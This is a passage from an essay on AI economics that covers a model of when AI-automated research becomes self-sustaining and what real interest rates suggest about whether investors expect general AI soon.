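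The AI that a laboratory uses itself is still worth little compared with its sales. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's AI use rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. His best guess is that the steepest part of the rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. At $600 a day, a thousand researchers would use $150 million of AI in a year of 250 working days, less than half a percent of OpenAI's annualised third-quarter revenue. AI could therefore completely change how a laboratory works without an outsider noticing anything in its accounts.

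### Is the feedback strong enough?

AI has begun to speed up AI research, but progress may not keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this acceleration would become *self-sustaining*, meaning progress would keep speeding up even with a fixed number of researchers and computers. Fully automating AI research would not guarantee this, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

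In their model, acceleration is self-sustaining if

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

Research effort combines people, AI and the computers used for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, where making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. The condition is then 1 × gain per point × 6.5 > 1, so each extra point has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

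One estimate puts the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. At that rate, algorithms that are 2.7 times as efficient raise research effort only about 1.75-fold, which is too little to find the next improvement of the same size equally quickly. By this estimate, the feedback makes AI progress faster but can't keep accelerating it.

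The 9% figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and experiments don't run faster when engineers work faster. If salaries are a third of research costs, as one estimate of model training costs suggests, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises total research effort by only about 3% per point.

The 15% threshold could also be too high. The paper lists estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. With tenfold progress and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the average gain of 9% per point would pass it. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came with the last four points, the recent gain would be 17% per point, above even the 15% threshold. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the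 calibration a loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. However efficient that stage becomes, the total compute can fall only by half, just as output could only double in the economy above. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps people pick apples, to model the common complaint that agents take only the low-hanging fruit.

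AI might also improve quickly in software and mathematics, where work is easy to check automatically, but not in messier work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near future than an acceleration in all abilities. Laboratories could then report extraordinary progress while the economy grew normally and general AI was still not close.

Their 15% test leaves out the revenue from better AI, which pays for more chips, which in turn produce better AI. This revenue loop is already running, since Anthropic spent more than half of its third-quarter revenue on computing. It could accelerate progress even if the research loop is too weak to do so alone. It also favours Christiano's expectation of large sales before general AI, because a laboratory that depends on this loop needs customers.

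### What interest rates would show

If investors expected general AI to make everyone much richer soon, interest rates should already be higher. People who expect to be rich in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using this as a test in 2023. In the standard model, the interest rate after inflation is

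r = ρ + γg

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer.

One example uses ρ = 1%, γ = 1 and a ten-year bond. Without general AI, consumption grows by 1.5% a year. With it, consumption grows at that rate for five years and then by 20% a year for the next five.

| Chance investors give to the boom | Ten-year interest rate after inflation |
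|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 3.1% |
| 25% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 6.1% |
| 100% | 11.8% |

If investors were nearly certain of an economic boom, they would push interest rates far above normal. A 10% chance of one would add only 0.6 percentage points, a rise that could easily be mistaken for the effect of something else. Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 2% in 2025, so most investors were probably not counting on a boom.

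Expecting a catastrophe should raise interest rates too, because people who may not live to spend their savings have less reason to save. In the same model, a 5% chance each year that everyone dies adds 5 percentage points to the interest rate. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors expected neither a boom nor a catastrophe soon, though they may have been wrong.

Interest rates are a much weaker test of whether investors expect general AI than of whether they expect faster growth. If general AI arrived but regulation or a shortage of machines kept growth at 3%, rates might hardly move even if investors had foreseen its arrival perfectly. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI might save more, which would lower rates, while companies that borrow to build data centres push rates up whether or not general AI is near. Low rates are compatible with Anthropic's valuation of over $2 trillion,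 since investors can expect one company to become very profitable without expecting the whole economy to grow faster.
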